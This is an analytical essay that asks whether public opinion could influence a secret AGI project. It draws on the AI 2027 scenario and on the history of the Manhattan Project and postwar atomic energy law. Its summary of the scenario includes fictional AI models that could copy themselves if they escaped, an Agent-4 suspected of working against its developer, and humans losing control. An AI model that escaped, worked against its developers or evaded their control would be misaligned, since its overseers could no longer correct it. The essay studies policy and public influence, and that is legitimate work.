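# Public opinion and secret national-security technology: what the historical record implies for a secret AGI project

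## The assumption being tested, and how public influence can be shown

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. Some forecasts of its arrival describe a project that a leading company and the US government run largely in secret, with the public learning of it too late to influence it. These forecasts rest on the passive-public assumption, which is that citizens have little or no effect on the decisive choices. If the assumption is correct, people who worry about AGI should spend their effort on the few officials and executives inside the project, but if it is wrong, informing voters, legislators and company staff is worthwhile.

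History offers some evidence on this question. Since the 1940s, American officials have developed several technologies in secret or in the name of national survival, including the atomic bomb, missile defences and the mass collection of telephone records. In each case the public eventually found out and some people objected, with widely varying results.

The belief that the public has little influence over national-security technology is much older than the worry about AI. In *The Politics of Failure*, a doctoral thesis on public opinion and nuclear arms control, Graham (1989) called it the conventional wisdom among many statesmen and policy-makers. He noted that senior scholars expected domestic politics to matter more in "low" policy, such as economics, than in "high" policy, such as nuclear strategy. Graham came to disagree, and his evidence is relevant to how the cases should be judged.

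### The public in *AI 2027*

In his widely read 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner forecast that AGI would arrive by 2027 and that some form of government AGI project would exist by 2027 or 2028. A later review, *Situational awareness: a two year scorecard*, graded eight of his major predictions against evidence from mid-2026. It rated three as on track, one as clearly wrong, and the other four as open or too early to grade.

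*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells a fuller story, month by month. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, through a series of increasingly capable models named Agent-1 to Agent-5. The scenario draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, and its stated aim is to predict accurately, not to give advice.

In AI 2027, a scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, the public first acts in late 2026, when 10,000 people join an anti-AI protest in Washington amid widespread fear of job losses. The protest has no effect on later events in the story. In the same months, the Department of Defense quietly expands its contracts with OpenBrain. In January 2027, the company decides not to release Agent-2, which its safety team thinks could survive and copy itself if it escaped. The only people who know what the model can do are 200 OpenBrain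 staff, 50 government officials and some Chinese spies. All 50 officials work in the executive branch. According to a note, Congress and the courts cannot stop the company because they are too slow, too divided or deferential to the president, and too poorly informed.

Secrecy tightens in the spring. New clearance rules push out employees who sympathise with AI safety, for fear that they might blow the whistle, and allied governments know nothing about the newest models. But the secrecy is never complete, and in July OpenBrain announces that it has achieved AGI and releases a smaller version of Agent-3. People use it, but only 25% approve of OpenBrain, while 60% disapprove. The White House knows the company is unpopular. It offers job training and unemployment insurance, points to the stock market, and returns its attention to the race with China.

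In October of the *AI 2027* scenario, a whistleblower gives the *New York Times* an internal OpenBrain memo arguing that Agent-4 may be working against the company. The scenario describes a massive backlash, amplified by Chinese and Russian propaganda bots. Congress subpoenas officials, executives and researchers. Many legislators call stopping AI their top priority, 20% of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem, and European leaders hold summits to demand a pause. The White House expands its contract with OpenBrain to create an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government representatives. It also considers replacing the chief executive but drops the idea after employees protest.

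The story then splits into two endings. In the one that Kokotajlo and colleagues found more plausible, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. A month later, China offers unprecedented concessions for a treaty and most Americans favour negotiating, but the President carries on because the United States is winning. In the other ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down because of "immense public pressure" and the members' own fears about the model.

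This public would be better described as late and dependent on insiders than as passive. It is hostile from the start, it stirs Congress within weeks of the leak, and in one ending it helps to turn a vote on which human survival depends. Two votes on a committee of ten separate the two endings. But the public learns the essential facts only from the leak, and it has no means of its own to stop the project. No court or election intervenes. The only law Congress passes in response to the public mood, in the slowdown ending, sends payments to displaced workers.

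Even their victory is small, since the pause in the published scenario gains only a few months. On a podcast, in AXRP's *50* (2026), Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, recalled trying to write an ending in which the slowdown lasted long enough to leave a comfortable margin for safety, but he could not find one that seemed realistic. In a 2026 sequel, AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the American and Chinese governments hold back superintelligence for a decade, but the group offers this as a recommendation and says it is not a prediction.

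### The 4% prediction

The polling company Gallup regularly asks Americans to name the most important problem facing the country. *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism*, a reply to critics from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, defends a prediction that only 4% would name AI in 2027, even with AI systems able to hack on their own. The host of the YouTube channel *AI Explained* had objected that such systems would cause far more discontent than that.

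The group's first reason was that AI's most frightening abilities will stay secret, so most people will have nothing to react to. Its second was that the Gallup figure is hard to move even for problems that worry many people, since climate change had scored 1% the month before. The critic would therefore have to believe that autonomous hacking would trouble Americans more than four times as much as climate change does.

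It is not quite clear how this fits with the 20% in the story. The figures are consistent if 4% describes the months before the leak, though the reply does not include that condition. This matters because, on that reading, a single newspaper story multiplies public concern by five. The public would then stay quiet mainly because of secrecy, and the assumption would depend on the project staying secret.

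The point about the poll is stronger. One key factor listed under the Metaculus question *What percentage of Americans will consider AI or advancement of computers/technology the most important problem in January 2028* is that immigration scored only 14%, inflation 9% and democracy 5%, although respondents may name several problems. By that measure, 4% is a respectable share and 20% is an enormous one. At one point, the question's 96 forecasters put the combined share for AI and technology at 11.7%. Early evidence also favoured the low number. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that entrants in the previous year's forecasting contest had overestimated how prominent AI would become as a public issue. In *The Coming AI Backlash*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire accepts that AI was missing from Gallup's list but still expects it to be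 the most important issue of the 2028 presidential election.

The public is quiet in *AI 2027* partly because the scenario is made of most-likely events. When another writer produced an alternative in which a market crash, a conflict over Taiwan and public protest slow AI down, AI Futures Project answered that this could well happen. Suppose each of these shocks has a 30% chance. None is likely enough to be included in such a scenario, but if the three are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. A scenario built this way will tend to leave out public unrest even if its writers think unrest is quite possible, so the omission should not be read as a finding that people won't protest.

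The timing of elections also matters. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* estimated that progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and moved the period of explosive AI progress to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. In the original scenario, that period runs from March 2027, when OpenBrain has a superhuman coder, to superintelligence in December, and there is no federal general election that year. On the revised dates, a presidential election could fall in the middle of the period.

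### Terms for comparing the cases

Officials securitize a technology when they present it as a matter of national survival and on that ground exempt it from the usual disclosure and political debate. A programme treated this way is a securitized project. Securitized projects are often secret, but securitization and secrecy can occur separately. A firm may hide a product for commercial reasons, and a government may invoke national survival for a missile whose planned sites are public. In *AI 2027*, the government securitizes AI in stages, as AI rises from fifth to second among the administration's priorities, clearances become compulsory, and the government wiretaps OpenBrain's employees.

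The secret phase is the time between a programme's start and the moment the public learns what it does. OpenBrain withholds Agent-2 in January 2027 and announces AGI in July, and the memo leaks in October. The secret phase therefore lasts six months if it ends with the announcement, or nine if it ends with the leak. For Agent-4 alone, it lasts about one month.

Response time runs from disclosure to the first binding change in policy. The Oversight Committee is formed in the same month as the leak, which is very fast, but its creation doesn't count as a binding change because the committee can stop the model and votes to continue. In the race ending, no binding change ever comes. *AI 2027* describes December 2027, a little over two months after the leak, as probably the last month in which humans had a plausible chance of keeping control. The historical cases can show how long Americans have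 usually needed to bring about a binding change.

Salience is how important people think an issue is compared with others, regardless of which side they take. In Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis* (2026), for example, 79% of the public worried that the government has no plan for the displacement of whole industries. At the time, hardly anyone named AI when Gallup asked about the country's most important problem. Politicians can ignore a large majority if its members vote on other issues. A campaign may therefore succeed without changing anyone's opinion, by making people care more about what they already believe.

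Displacement occurs when a restricted activity continues in another form, place or agency. The slowdown ending contains an example. OpenBrain shuts down the dangerous model, Agent-4, and builds a more transparent one. The President then uses emergency production powers to transfer most of the computing power of five rival companies to OpenBrain, which continues to work towards superintelligence with more computing power than before. Anyone who assessed events only up to the vote would record a public victory and miss this continued development.

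### How protest reaches a decision

Jeffrey Knopf's Stanford thesis, *Domestic politics, citizen activism, and U. S. nuclear arms control policy*, examines how activism influences policymakers. It compares the Eisenhower and Kennedy administrations, during the protests against nuclear testing, with the Reagan administration, during the campaign for a nuclear freeze and the later one for a comprehensive test ban. Knopf found that citizens' movements affected policy in every case, though the kind, size and route of the effect differed. He identified four mechanisms, each with its own conditions for success. In all four, activists work through another party, so they can succeed only if that party exists and has a reason to respond.

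*Electoral pressure* arises when a movement draws attention to an issue, voters who share its concern begin to consider the issue when they vote, and officeholders fear losing their seats. For this to happen, people outside the movement must broadly agree with it, voters must care enough about the issue for it to affect their votes, and an election must be close enough to worry officeholders.

Activists can also alter *the debate among elites*, meaning the politicians, experts and commentators who argue over policy in public. A president has the most freedom when these people agree. Protest can break the consensus or change which coalition wins in Congress. This requires some respectable dissent to build on, and a chance for the new coalition to vote on funding, a treaty or a law.

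*Bureaucratic politics* is a less visible route. Movements produce ideas, and an official who is losing an argument inside the executive branch may find one of them useful. The government must be divided and the proposal must serve one of the factions, but it doesn't need majority support in the polls. Of the four routes, this one seems best suited to a partly secret programme, because the officials involved already know what is hidden from the public.

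The last mechanism works through *foreign governments*, mainly the Soviet Union in Knopf's cases. A rival makes a public offer, a domestic movement takes it up, and the president finds it awkward to refuse. This requires a foreign government that wants a deal or wants to appear to want one. In *AI 2027*, China makes such an offer in November 2027 and the American public favours it, but the President refuses.

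Americans in Knopf's cases already knew that their government tested bombs and deployed missiles, whereas the public may not know the basic facts about a secret AGI project. His four mechanisms explain what can happen after disclosure, but not how disclosure happens. They also leave out courts and a company's own staff, although employees win one of the few clear concessions in *AI 2027*.

Graham compared more than 500 surveys from 1938 to 1988 with government decisions in four arms control efforts: the international control of atomic energy, the limited test ban, the first strategic arms agreements together with the treaty on missile defence, and the second round of strategic arms talks. From this he developed a scale of how much public agreement it takes to influence policy.

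| Share of the public in favour | Effect on decisions, according to Graham |
|---|---|
| Under 50% | Rarely influences decision-makers |
| 50–59% | A popular president can defy it, but gives the opposition an opening |
| 60–69% | Influences policy even against powerful bureaucratic interests |
| 70–79% | Moves the political system and deters opponents from challenging the decision |
| 80% or more | Sweeps opposition away |

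The steps look more exact than four cases can support. Graham himself held that the level of support was only one of three factors, along with how well rival activists understood public opinion and how skilfully they spoke to it. The scale also measures which side people take, so Gallup's 4% or 20% cannot be placed on it. A person who names inflation as the country's worst problem may also want a ban on superintelligence.

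### What would count as evidence of influence

If 70% of Americans want a treaty and the government signs one, the public may still have had no influence on the decision.

Leaders may have produced the opinion themselves. A president who decides on a treaty for strategic reasons will campaign for it, and polls may then show more support for a decision already made. Graham tested one version of this idea, in which beliefs pass from a policy elite of less than 10% of the public to an attentive 25 to 40% and then to everyone else. He found no evidence for it. Mass attitudes on arms control were fairly stable and resisted pressure from officials. But this result does not account for secrecy. Officials who cannot persuade the public may still control what information it gets, and in a secret project they have almost complete control.

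Opinion and policy may also respond to the same events. Graham's findings make this worry more serious, since he concluded that ordinary people form their views from real events that the media report to them directly. Voters and the National Security Council learn of a fallout accident or a Soviet launch in the same week, so both may change their positions without either influencing the other. The Oversight Committee in *AI 2027* raises the same problem. It is created after the public backlash, but Kokotajlo and colleagues write that the White House was growing nervous before the leak and also feared the company's power.

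A historian can also make the opposite error and miss influence that the public did have. A government may drop a plan because it expects an outcry, leaving no protest for the historian to find. Or officials may react to public opinion that they have mostly imagined. Graham thought that leaders usually mistake the views of the politically active for those of the population. Leaders act on what they believe public opinion to be, and polls alone do not record that belief.

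Measuring the public's counterfactual influence means estimating the difference between what happened and what would have happened without public pressure. Nobody can observe what would have happened, but some kinds of evidence narrow the range of possibilities.

Internal records are the best evidence of public influence. Graham wanted scholars to demonstrate influence from primary documents rather than rely mainly on interviews with participants or on other people's histories. Minutes and memoranda were written before anyone knew the outcome, and they can show officials weighing public reaction against military or diplomatic aims. Memoirs are less trustworthy, since few presidents like to recall yielding to public pressure. Documents can also mislead, since an adviser who already wants a test ban may cite public alarm to support the case for one. A reference to public opinion in the minutes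 is therefore stronger evidence when the person making it does so reluctantly.

Timing can rule out protests as the cause of a change if officials had settled on it before the protests began. If the change came later, showing that the protests caused it requires checking what else happened in between, such as a failed test, a budget crisis or a new offer from abroad. Timing gives the best evidence of public influence when a programme had a fixed schedule and departed from it soon after the pressure began, while its technical and strategic rationale stayed the same.

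The strongest evidence of public influence is a decision that officials took against their own stated preferences. When a president has written that he wants to continue, and then stops, something outside his own judgement moved him, which leaves far fewer possible causes to consider. In *AI 2027*, the White House meets this test when it considers replacing OpenBrain's chief executive and gives up the idea after employees protest. The committee's vote to slow down does not meet it, because the members were already afraid of Agent-4. The scenario's two endings share the same leak and the same public anger up to that vote, but the votes go opposite ways, so public pressure cannot have been sufficient to cause the slowdown, though it may have contributed.

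Examining a single vote or signature is also too narrow. Graham insisted on following a policy from the agenda through negotiation and ratification to implementation, and criticised scholars who looked only at the middle stages. Citizens may force a subject onto the agenda but have no say in the terms. They may also win a treaty, and the agencies that opposed it may then continue the same work under another name.

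## The Manhattan Project, 1942–1945

The Manhattan Project was the American programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. The Army Corps of Engineers ran it from 1942 under General Leslie Groves. Two huge plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and Hanford, Washington, produced uranium and plutonium, and a laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, designed the weapons. Robert Patterson, the Under Secretary of War, put the workforce at 120,000 in *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (1945). The project had spent $2.19 billion by the end of 1946, according to figures from Groves quoted in *The Role of Congress in the Strategic Posture of the United States* (Pry, 2010). The public learned the project's purpose on 6 August 1945, when the United States bombed Hiroshima.

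The Manhattan Project comes closer to the passive-public assumption than any of the later cases. Measured from President Roosevelt's authorisation in March 1942, the secret phase lasted almost three years and five months, and officials made both decisive choices, to build the bomb and to drop it on cities, during that time. Historians can still follow much of what those officials were thinking. As Shapin remarks in a review of Alex Wellerstein's *Restricted Data*, a history of nuclear secrecy, secrecy regimes oblige people to keep documents that might otherwise be shredded.

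### How the work stayed hidden

Roosevelt authorised the project in a short note to Vannevar Bush, who headed the government's wartime research office, and demanded "absolute secrecy". Wellerstein writes in *Documents from Restricted Data*, a selection of the sources behind his book, that officials came to treat the phrase as a mandate to conceal even the existence of a secret project.

Bush already favored recruiting physicists, the people best able to guess what was going on, even when their reliability was in question. When the Navy refused to clear Arthur Compton, a leading fission researcher who had signed some political petitions, Bush overruled it. He reasoned that a scientist of doubtful reliability could spread less under a secrecy oath and observation than if left outside. He even thought that if a bomb seemed likely soon, it might be wise to take in "practically every physicist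 in the country" with the relevant background. Recruitment therefore served partly as censorship, because it bound to secrecy many of the people who could have warned the public.

Groves imposed compartmentalization, so each group knew only what its own task required. Los Alamos scientists disliked the rule, and in June 1943 their director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, wrote a policy that sought a compromise between Groves's version and the free exchange they wanted. The physicist Henry Smyth, who ran two divisions, joked that the rules forbade him to talk to himself. At Oak Ridge, as Pry recounts, the government took over thousands of acres of farmland and gave more than 1,000 residents three weeks to leave, without explaining why to them or the state governor. Within months, the site had become a closed city of 75,000 workers and their families, where workers had orders not to discuss their jobs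 even at home.

The press censored itself at the government's request. On 28 June 1943 Byron Price, the director of the Office of Censorship, sent a confidential note to 2,000 daily newspapers, 11,000 weeklies and every radio station in the country. The New York Review of Science Fiction (2017) reprints its wording. Price asked editors to keep out any mention of atom smashing, atomic energy or atomic fission, of military uses for radioactive materials, heavy water or cyclotrons, and of a list of elements that included uranium and thorium. The note also revealed to some 13,000 newspaper offices that the government cared about the subject. It carried no fine or threat. The Office of Censorship's *Code of Wartime Practices for American Broadcasters* (1943) addressed station managers as voluntary censors of their own operations.

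Price later called the project the "best-kept single secret of the war". History News Network's *The Time a Cleveland Newspaper Divulged the Manhattan Project* reports that Wellerstein thinks it was closer to an open secret in Washington, where word had spread that the Army was working on a super-weapon involving atomic energy. The project's own official history partly supports this view. The Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* (2014) reports that security agents handled over 1,500 cases in which classified information reached unauthorised people. Most seem to have been careless talk. In 1943, several Protestant ministers in the South preached about the devastating energy in tiny amounts of uranium-235, and agents traced the sermons to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago.

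The worst press leak came from a columnist on holiday, according to Wellerstein (2013) in *The worst of the Manhattan Project leaks*. John Raper of the *Cleveland Press* published an article headed "Forbidden City" on 13 March 1944. He named Los Alamos, estimated its population at 5,000 to 6,000, identified Oppenheimer as the man in charge, described how mechanics passed unfinished parts from one to another, and repeated local talk of tremendous explosions. His guesses about the project's purpose included chemical weapons and a beam that would stop aircraft engines. Groves prevented further syndication, and the censors stopped *Time* from running a related story. Groves also considered having Raper drafted and sent to the Pacific, but dropped the idea when he learned that Raper was in his sixties.

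In a letter to Groves about the article, the military commander at Los Alamos reported having heard that everyone in Santa Fe knew of a scientific project on the hill, but that their curiosity had faded after some months when they learned nothing more. Local people knew the project's size and location and that it was guarded, but because they did not know its purpose, they had little to object to. Outsiders with technical training could work out more. Seven Indian scientists who toured the United States in early 1945 asked to see the uranium plant in Tennessee. When alarmed officials looked for a leak, the scientists replied that they had deduced what the plant was for.

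Wellerstein credits luck for much of the project's success in staying secret, and the official history credits patriotism and loyalty to the soldiers more than the threat of punishment. Soviet spies still penetrated the project, and by 1945 the Soviet government knew far more about the American bomb than almost any member of Congress did.

### The money and Congress

Only Congress could fund the project, so its leaders feared American legislators as well as enemy agents. Wellerstein points out that if members of Congress had learned of the bomb, they could have stopped the project by cutting its money or forcing a public debate, while Germany probably could not have stopped it even if it had known.

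At first the War Department avoided asking Congress for money for the project. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, Roosevelt approved full-scale plants on 28 December 1942, after Bush had sent him a report that itemised $500 million in costs. That was less than a quarter of what the project would cost. In a document held by the National Security Archive, officials recommended that the Army sign contracts beyond its available funds and that the president seek at least $315 million from Congress early in 1943. By Groves's account, however, the early money came from funds the department already held. The first year for which the project had to request new money was fiscal year 1945, and the War Department hid those requests in larger ones, chiefly under the headings "Engineer Service, Army" and "Expediting Production".

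Funding the project secretly required help from inside Congress. In early 1944, Secretary of War Henry Stimson, Army Chief of Staff George Marshall and Bush met House Speaker Sam Rayburn, Majority Leader John McCormack and Minority Leader Joseph Martin. They described the weapon, its cost and the timetable. The House leaders agreed at once to help. Rayburn would learn in advance where the funding request was in the bill, and the leaders would tell a few members of the Appropriations Committee not to question it. Four senators received a similar briefing.

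The arrangement held. In Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, the *New York Times* reporter Catie Edmondson describes reading the floor debates on the 1944 bill, which contained $800 million for the bomb, and finding that nobody asked about "expediting production". One senator had been invited to the secret meeting by telephone an hour beforehand and told not to let his staff know where he was going. Rayburn later told a historian that he had caught one of the briefed congressmen talking to a reporter. He said he told the reporter that a good American would not write the story, and the reporter did not write it.

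Pry disputes the common belief that Congress played no part, and he is right that the project could not have gone ahead without these leaders. But they were only seven of the 531 members of Congress. They consented on behalf of colleagues who did not know about the project, and they agreed to keep those colleagues from asking about it.

Some members of Congress noticed anyway. Senator Harry Truman chaired a committee that investigated waste in defence contracts, and in 1943 its staff began asking about the plant at Pasco. Stimson telephoned him on 17 June. According to the transcript reprinted in Stoff's *Manhattan Project* (1991), when Stimson said that the plant was part of a very important secret development, Truman interrupted, "you won't have to say another word to me." Truman was less comfortable in March 1944, after the War Department refused to let him send a representative to the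 site. He gave way again, but put in writing that the department alone would answer for any waste, as Makhijani (2015) recounts in *From Pearl Harbor to Hiroshima*. He did not learn the full story until he became president in April 1945.

Representative Albert Engel, a Michigan Republican who often inspected military sites at his own expense, was harder to put off. He sat on the subcommittee that handled the Army's funding, and his requests to visit Oak Ridge had been refused without explanation. On 23 February 1945 he wrote to Stimson that he had heard of scientists selling Roosevelt a scheme for "breaking down the atom", and that a barrel of the product would destroy Berlin. He thought this far-fetched. He threatened to attack the War Department's budget and air the rumours in public unless it told him more.

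Patterson and Groves went to see Engel and two friendlier colleagues within days. Patterson told them that he did not know what the project was himself, that eminent scientists and capable companies backed it, and that public discussion would do great harm. Engel answered that he had a duty to find out how the money was being spent and that he would demand an investigation. In his memorandum to Stimson, Patterson described a "growing restlessness and impatience" in Congress. He recommended showing Engel a rough breakdown of spending on land, housing and roads, which he expected to satisfy him "for the time being". He also recommended letting four carefully chosen legislators tour the two main sites.

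Groves recalled in a 1965 interview (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, *General Leslie Groves's Interview*) that he and Stimson spent an afternoon wording a letter to hold off Engel's speech. Engel never gave the speech. Roosevelt approved a visit to Oak Ridge for him and a few others, and Truman confirmed it after Roosevelt's death. Groves later wrote that the visitors were so impressed that they asked whether the site needed more money. Edmondson advises some caution about Groves's recollections, and she found no record of what Engel thought.

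This is a well-documented case of pressure on a secret programme. Officials recorded their reluctance at the time, then allowed a visit they had refused for more than a year. One man secured the visit because he sat on the relevant subcommittee and made a credible threat to talk. He gained a tour and probably some cost figures, but the project continued as before.

### Dissent inside the project

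While the bomb was secret, only people who knew of it could object to its use, and few did. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr, whom the British had brought out of occupied Europe, argued in a July 1944 memorandum that continued secrecy was a mistake and that only openness between nations could prevent an arms race. He met both Roosevelt and Churchill but persuaded neither. Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos late that year, but most of his colleagues kept working as Germany's defeat approached.

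Organised dissent came mainly from the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago. In June 1945 a committee there, led by the physicist James Franck, sent the Franck Report to the War Department. La Radioactivité's *The Scientists who opposed dropping atomic bombs on Japan* lists seven members, including Leo Szilard and Glenn Seaborg. They argued that the United States could not keep its monopoly for long, that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust needed for international control, and that an arms race would follow. They proposed showing the bomb to representatives of other countries in a desert or on a barren island. They also considered what the excluded public would think, and doubted that Americans who understood the weapon's effects would want their country to be the first to use it.

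The Interim Committee, which Stimson had set up to advise him on atomic policy, instead recommended using the bomb as soon as possible, without warning, on a war plant or military installation surrounded by homes. Its panel of four senior physicists, including Oppenheimer and Compton, considered the alternatives and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use" (reproduced by the bookseller Ptak, 2008). A handful of people therefore considered and rejected the idea of a demonstration.

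In July, Compton asked Farrington Daniels, the laboratory's director, to find out what the rest of the Chicago staff thought. Section chiefs showed five options to some of their people, who wrote down a number and sealed it in an envelope. Daniels (1945), in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*, reported 150 votes:

| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use the bomb in whatever way is militarily most effective | 23 | 15% |
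| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| Give an experimental demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
| Withhold military use, but demonstrate the bomb publicly | 16 | 11% |
| Keep the weapon as secret as possible and do not use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

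Ptak remarks that people read the result to suit their needs. The top three rows together show that 87% accepted military use at some stage, and the middle three show that 83% wanted a demonstration of some kind. Both totals include the most popular answer, a "military demonstration in Japan", which could mean a bomb on an empty stretch of coast or one on a naval base full of people. The sample was also limited. Daniels left out the Argonne laboratory and the patent division, about a third of the remaining academic staff did not vote, and nobody put the same options to Los Alamos or Oak Ridge. Still, only 15% chose the course closest to the one the government followed.

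Szilard tried to reach the president directly with *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), dated 17 July, the day after the first successful test. He and 69 colleagues began by noting that Americans were unaware of discoveries that might soon affect them. They asked Truman not to use the bomb unless the United States had published detailed surrender terms and Japan, knowing them, had refused, and even then to weigh his moral responsibilities before deciding. The signers ranged from Szilard and Eugene Wigner to junior chemists and research assistants. Of the seven members of Franck's committee, only Szilard and J. J. Nickson signed.

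Groves had the petition classified and made sure that Truman never saw it, according to WGBH. In 1963, a newspaper article headed *Secret Revealed After 18 Years* still reported the suppression as news. Gene Dannen, who has published the petition's text, found two later lists in the same archive file that sort the signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and give the dates when many of them left the project. He infers that officials used the lists to retaliate. His suspicion is reasonable, but the lists alone do not prove that anyone lost a job for signing.

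The physicist Edward Teller refused to sign Szilard's petition. He told Szilard that it was not his place to decide how the military used the weapon, and that combat use might even be for the best if it convinced people that the next war would be fatal. He felt entitled to pursue only one cause, which was lifting the secrecy so that the public could learn the facts. Szilard disagreed with him about the bombing but also thought that the public had to know.

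The petition probably would not have changed much even if Truman had read it. Stimson and his advisers had decided weeks earlier to use the bomb, and the military finalised its strike order on 25 July. The episode shows how little influence insiders have when they can appeal only to their own chain of command. Unlike Engel, who could threaten to make a speech, the scientists could only submit their petition to the people whose plans it opposed.

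### Fear of a reckoning after the war

Secrecy may not have removed public influence entirely, because the officials knew that the secret would end with the war and that someone would then ask what $2 billion had bought.

Officials privately worried about the criticism they would face if the project failed. On 3 March 1945, a week after the clash with Engel, James Byrnes, who directed the Office of War Mobilization, advised Roosevelt to have independent scientists judge whether the project should continue. He warned that failure would bring "relentless investigation and criticism". According to Stimson's published account of the decision to use the bomb, twelve days later he was answering a distinguished official who feared that the whole project was "a lemon". Groves had the same worry. After he and Stimson briefed Truman on 25 April, Groves noted that the new president "did not show any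 concern over the amount of funds being spent". In *The Most Awful Responsibility: Documents*, Wellerstein describes Groves's relief as obvious.

Officials expected the public to judge the project eventually, but this gave them little reason for restraint. A bomb that ended the war would justify the spending, while they would have to explain an unfinished or unused one to people like Engel. In an undergraduate thesis, *The Evolution of the Decision to Drop the Atomic Bomb*, Tyson (1990) argues that this pressure to account for the project shaped the decisions about using the bomb.

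The public probably had little influence on the bombing itself, and if anything made it more likely. *Hiroshima AND Nagasaki*, an essay on the website Antiwar.com, says that Byrnes warned Roosevelt of a scandal if the bomb went unused, but his March memorandum was about the possibility that the project would fail. Stimson wrote that the common aim throughout the war had been to be the first to produce the weapon and to use it. If that is true, fear of Congress reinforced a course that officials had already chosen. The clearest effects of that fear were the cost figures that Patterson offered and the tour of Oak Ridge.

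### Opinion in August 1945

Public opinion might also have made no difference because most Americans agreed with using the atomic bomb. In a Gallup poll in August 1945, 85% approved of using it on Japanese cities and 10% disapproved. A *Fortune* survey published that autumn offered more choices. About 54% thought the country had been right to use the two bombs as it did, and nearly 23% wished it had quickly dropped many more before Japan could surrender. About 14% would have begun with a demonstration on an unpopulated area, and under 5% would not have used the bomb at all.

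On Graham's scale, 85% support is enough to overcome any opposition. These answers are strong evidence against the idea that secrecy let officials defy the public, since a country that hated the war with Japan and wanted its soldiers home would very likely have backed the bomb in July as well.

But poll respondents were judging a weapon that had apparently worked. They learned of it from the government that had used it, and they learned of Japan's surrender within days. The government also released the technical facts, in a history of the project called the Smyth Report. On 2 August, before the first bomb fell, Stimson, Groves and others were still arguing over whether to publish it. Truman approved it after Nagasaki, and it appeared on 12 August. It did not mention that scientists had proposed a demonstration or petitioned the president.

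The Chicago scientists voted before the bombing and knew what the weapon was. Even excluding the ambiguous option of a demonstration in Japan, 37% of them chose a demonstration away from the battlefield, compared with 14% in *Fortune*'s survey. Scientists are not typical citizens, and the questions differed, so knowledge cannot explain the whole gap. But the gap does suggest that some of the public's near-unanimity depended on hearing only one side.

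The August figures also do not show that voters would have supported the project from the start. A public debate in 1943 would have been about spending an enormous sum on a weapon that many scientists were not sure would work, while the Army needed labour and materials everywhere. The officials who hid the money evidently did not want to risk that debate. Secrecy probably did more to protect the building of the bomb than its use. It also postponed public argument about what should happen to atomic energy after the war. The scientists began that argument within weeks, once they could lobby Congress openly.

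## Civilian control of atomic energy and the hydrogen bomb decision, 1945–1950

By the time Congress decided who should run atomic energy, nearly every American knew that the bomb existed. In surveys from the summer of 1946, 98% of respondents had heard of it, including some who had never heard of the United Nations (Eberhart, 2020, an article first published in the 1940s). In the autumn of 1949, officials began to argue about a far more powerful weapon, the hydrogen bomb, and hardly anyone outside the government knew about the debate. Many of the same people took part in both disputes, so they offer a rough comparison between an open decision and a nearly closed one.

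### The scientists go to Congress

On 3 October 1945, Truman asked Congress for a law on atomic energy, and Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced a bill the same day. The Army had helped write it, according to The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. The May-Johnson bill would have created a part-time commission, open to military officers, with sweeping powers over nuclear research. May, who chaired the House Military Affairs Committee, heard Groves, Bush and other wartime leaders on 9 October and hoped to finish quickly.

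Many of the scientists who built the bomb objected to the bill, especially at Chicago and Oak Ridge. Atomic Archive explains that they had put up with military control of research during the war but wanted to exchange findings freely in peacetime. They particularly disliked the penalties for breaking security, which went up to ten years in prison and a $100,000 fine. But some of their most famous colleagues found the bill acceptable, including Enrico Fermi and, with misgivings, Oppenheimer.

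Szilard's wartime petition had reached only the officials whose plans it opposed. Now he and his colleagues could appeal to the press and to legislators, who could vote on the matter. Scientists at the project's sites formed local associations, which joined that autumn as the Federation of Atomic Scientists, soon renamed the Federation of American Scientists. Its members went to Washington to explain nuclear physics to congressmen and reporters. They had little money but enormous prestige. *Fallout* (Boyer, 1998) describes how, after Hiroshima, the public listened almost reverently even to graduate students who had worked on the bomb.

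Senator Arthur Vandenberg of Michigan held up the bill with a parliamentary manoeuvre, and as support for it fell in late 1945, Truman withdrew his own. Brien McMahon, a first-term senator from Connecticut, persuaded the Senate to create a special committee on atomic energy with himself as chair. He held daily hearings and introduced a rival bill on 20 December.

This is good evidence that the scientists had influence. The War Department wanted its bill passed fast, and the president backed it at first but dropped it within three months. The scientists also had help from inside the government, however. Some of Truman's staff thought the bill gave the military too much power, and one of them, the lawyer James Newman, helped draft McMahon's replacement bill. This fits Knopf's bureaucratic route, since the protest strengthened officials who already had doubts. McMahon had a personal reason to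 take up the cause, because it made him, a junior senator, chairman of an important committee.

### The spy scare and the final Act

McMahon's bill proposed full-time civilian commissioners with custody of the country's atomic weapons and encouraged the free circulation of basic science. Groves thought the bill's security provisions were weak and the military's role was too small. On 1 February 1946, Truman (1946) wrote to McMahon that Congress should pass a sound law "with utmost speed", and the White House released the letter the next day.

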